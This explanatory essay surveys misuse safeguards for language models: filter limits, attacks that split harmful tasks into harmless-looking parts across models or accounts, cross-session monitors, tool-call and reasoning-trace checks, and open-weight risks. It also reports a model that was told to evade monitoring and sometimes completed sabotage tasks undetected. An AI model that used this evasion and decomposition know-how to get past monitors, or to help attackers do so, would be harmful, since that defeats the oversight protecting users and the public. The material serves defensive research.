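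They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is true if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model and attacker. The theorems don't estimate how often a particular classifier fails or how much work an attacker must do, which bug bounties try to measure. Even without such a guarantee, a classifier can deter casual users and slow down experts.

### Harmless answers that combine

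A person can also ask for the harmless parts of a harmful project separately and combine them afterwards. The filter may judge every part correctly, since none is harmful alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always help an attacker, who has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. For example, someone could get a model to write a forbidden text one letter at a time, but only if they already knew the text.

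The parts need not all come from one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker might use a well-guarded frontier model for the difficult but harmless work and a weaker, unguarded model for the easy but harmful work.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 biology questions for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's replies, it answered 50.6% correctly. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the difference is still large.

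In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure how much a set of answers helps an attacker. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 2 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is about 0.02, though confidence again rises ninefold. The measure weights the second case less because the attacker still knows almost nothing.

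They then asked what it would cost to guarantee that no single exchange leaks more than an amount ε on average. One way is to return the model's answer with probability

t = ε / L

and otherwise to return nothing. L is the largest average leakage that any one question could cause, and t cannot exceed 1. With invented numbers, if L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the system answers 5% of the questions it applies this rule to. If an attacker can ask 20 questions and the developer wants to keep the *total* leakage below 0.1, ε drops to 0.005 and the system answers only 0.25%. Even this assumes that the leaks simply add up, and related answers could reveal more together.

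Honest users lose the same proportion of answers. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit for any method that provides such a guarantee. This limit mainly affects honest users whose questions are close to the forbidden ones, so a virologist could lose much more than someone asking about poetry.

The guarantee limits helpfulness so much because it applies equally to all users and doesn't take their earlier requests into account. A developer that knows who its customers are, or keeps a record of their requests, can give most of them more help.

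### Identity checks and review across sessions

An identity check would let a developer answer a virologist's questions while refusing the same questions from a stranger. It can't reveal what the virologist intends to do with the answers, but it makes it easier to hold people responsible and harder for banned users to return under new names.

Account-level review looks at a user's requests together. In the system that Brown and colleagues built in 2025, a classifier scores each request, and the system keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's history. A language model then assesses these together for signs of misuse. This method raised the score of Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller safety classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because it was worse at connecting the requests.

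The system still produced many false alarms when harmful requests were a small share of a user's traffic. It also assumed that all of an attacker's requests came from one account. Identity checks could make this assumption more realistic, but the experiment did not include them.

Other monitors compare requests from different accounts. In a 2025 espionage campaign against thirty targets, the attackers had divided their work into innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic later uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to do this quickly enough to stop an attack. Their system works in four steps:

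1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. The system checks whether the request is suspicious enough alone, or whether several moderately suspicious ones have collected in the group.
4. If so, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

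About 99% of traffic skips the last step and has almost no extra delay. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. Six people with full access to the system's workings spent two months attacking successive versions, and the researchers used the failures to improve the design. They found that the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same attack under different accounts.

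Brown and colleagues say that the system does not solve the problem. Its false-alarm rate is far higher than the rate Anthropic reports for its own classifiers, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Its advantage over an ordinary monitor also shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. For now, a flag from this kind of system seems better suited to prompting human review than to banning someone automatically.

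### Tool calls as outputs

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful answer because it acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. It might use one to break into a computer and then end with a short, polite message. A filter that reads only the final message would miss the break-in.

A tool call may even be part of the reasoning trace. gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, divides its output into channels. According to OpenAI's guide to the format, one channel holds the final answer, another holds the trace, and a third holds commentary and most calls to tools that outside developers supply. But the models usually call their built-in web browser and Python tools in the same channel as the trace. A developer who exempted that whole channel from misuse checks would also exempt the models' web searches and the code they run.

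It makes more sense to separate reasoning from output by where the text goes. Text that only the model will read again is reasoning. Anything that reaches a person, another agent or other software is output, and a classifier should check it before it takes effect. Tool results are new input and need a check too, because a web page can contain instructions the user never typed.

During training, graders can likewise score tool calls without reading the reasoning between them. This separation is imperfect because a model can write notes to itself as comments in the code it runs.

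Timing also matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to leave out a tool call that a classifier has cut off halfway, because software can't read the incomplete instruction. But the classifier can't undo calls that have already run. A developer therefore has to check each call before it runs, which adds some delay.

Here too, calls that look harmless on their own may combine into an attack, but this is easier to detect when one agent makes all the calls in one session. In the 2026 experiments by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor caught essentially all attacks that stayed within one session, at a false-alarm rate of 5% of sessions. That rate is too high for automatic blocking on a large service, but the result suggests that a monitor that reads the whole session can catch much of what it would miss by reading only the latest call.

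### Exposure of the raw trace

OpenAI warns that it did not train the reasoning traces of gpt-oss to the same safety standards as the answers. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show raw traces to end users, because the traces may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It recommends showing a filtered summary instead, as ChatGPT does.

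Hiding the trace is harder when a model uses tools. If gpt-oss calls a tool in the middle of its reasoning, it needs that reasoning back to continue. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* therefore tells companies that host the model to return the raw trace to their customers' software, which sends it back with the tool's result. The customer is supposed to keep the trace from end users, but a malicious customer could read it. A hosting company can avoid this risk by keeping the trace on its own servers between calls.

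Alongside cybersecurity and biology, Claude Fable 5's classifiers cover requests that try to extract even a summarised version of the model's thinking. Bricken and colleagues do not give a specific reason for including these requests, but the purpose may be to prevent misuse, distillation or both.

If a user persuades a model to repeat its reasoning trace in the answer, the output classifier checks the repeated text along with the rest of the answer. A developer can also run a classifier on any trace it decides to display, but a strict classifier would block many traces that discuss a harmful request and end in a safe answer.

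### Open weights

People who download a model's weights can run it without a classifier or a summariser. They don't need an account, so the developer can't check their identity or compare their sessions. They can also ignore OpenAI's advice on handling gpt-oss traces. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and further training can remove those, as in the version of Qwen3-8B without refusals.

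Companies that host open models can restore the external safeguards for their customers. This helps against casual misuse, but it does not stop an attacker who has the hardware to run the model themselves.

The best protection is therefore the decision whether to release the weights. A developer could base it on what Brown and colleagues call misuse uplift, the extra help that a strong model gives an attacker who already has a weaker, unguarded one:

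uplift = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. For an open-weight release, it would be prudent to measure r_attack with all safeguards removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 45%. The release then adds 5 percentage points if existing open models complete 40% of the tasks, and 35 points if they complete 10%. The developer can't reduce this increase later by adding a classifier. The argument by Jones and colleagues suggests that the developer should also test the new model in combination with others.

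Open-weight developers have an unusually strong reason to train refusals into the model. They may also be tempted to train the trace, because anyone can read it. OpenAI left the gpt-oss trace less restricted and describes access to it as a resource for analysis and safety research. This makes the model easier to monitor, but it leaves deployers to keep harmful traces from their users.

### Reading the trace at run time

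When a model stays on its developer's servers, a run-time monitor can recover some of what a filter on requests and answers misses. For example, it may find a disguised request already decoded in the trace, as with o1 and the coded question about untraceable payments. This weakens the attacker's advantage in Ball and colleagues' main proof, where the filter has too little computing power to find the hidden instruction. A trace may also include the model's interpretation of what the user is trying to do, or show an agent's next steps before it takes them.

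Reading the trace helps less when an attacker divides a task among several accounts. Each agent receives only a harmless part, so its reasoning will probably look harmless too. Comparing sessions is a better defence in that case, but no monitor can detect an intention the user has kept out of every conversation.

It is also unclear how much a trace monitor would add against misuse. OpenAI's best-known evidence that traces help a monitor comes from a model cheating on coding tests. A misuse monitor would have to handle traces that explore a harmful plan and then reject it. The developer could use the trace to interpret an answer or tool call, and block only if that output is harmful.

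A developer that uses the trace in this way needs it to stay informative to protect against misuse as well as scheming. Misuse may make this harder than scheming does, because a malicious user can ask the model to conceal something, while a scheming model needs its own reason to do so. OpenAI's adversarial tests of Astra resemble this kind of misuse because the researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected by internal monitors.

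OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a trace monitor should still catch much of the planning for a long cyberattack, but could miss a short harmful answer that the model produces with almost no reasoning. An output classifier has a better chance of catching such an answer, because the harmful content is in the text it checks. If traces became uninformative, a developer that had relaxed its classifiers on answers and tool calls because its trace monitor worked well would lose much more protection than one that had kept those classifiers strict and used the monitor only as an additional layer.
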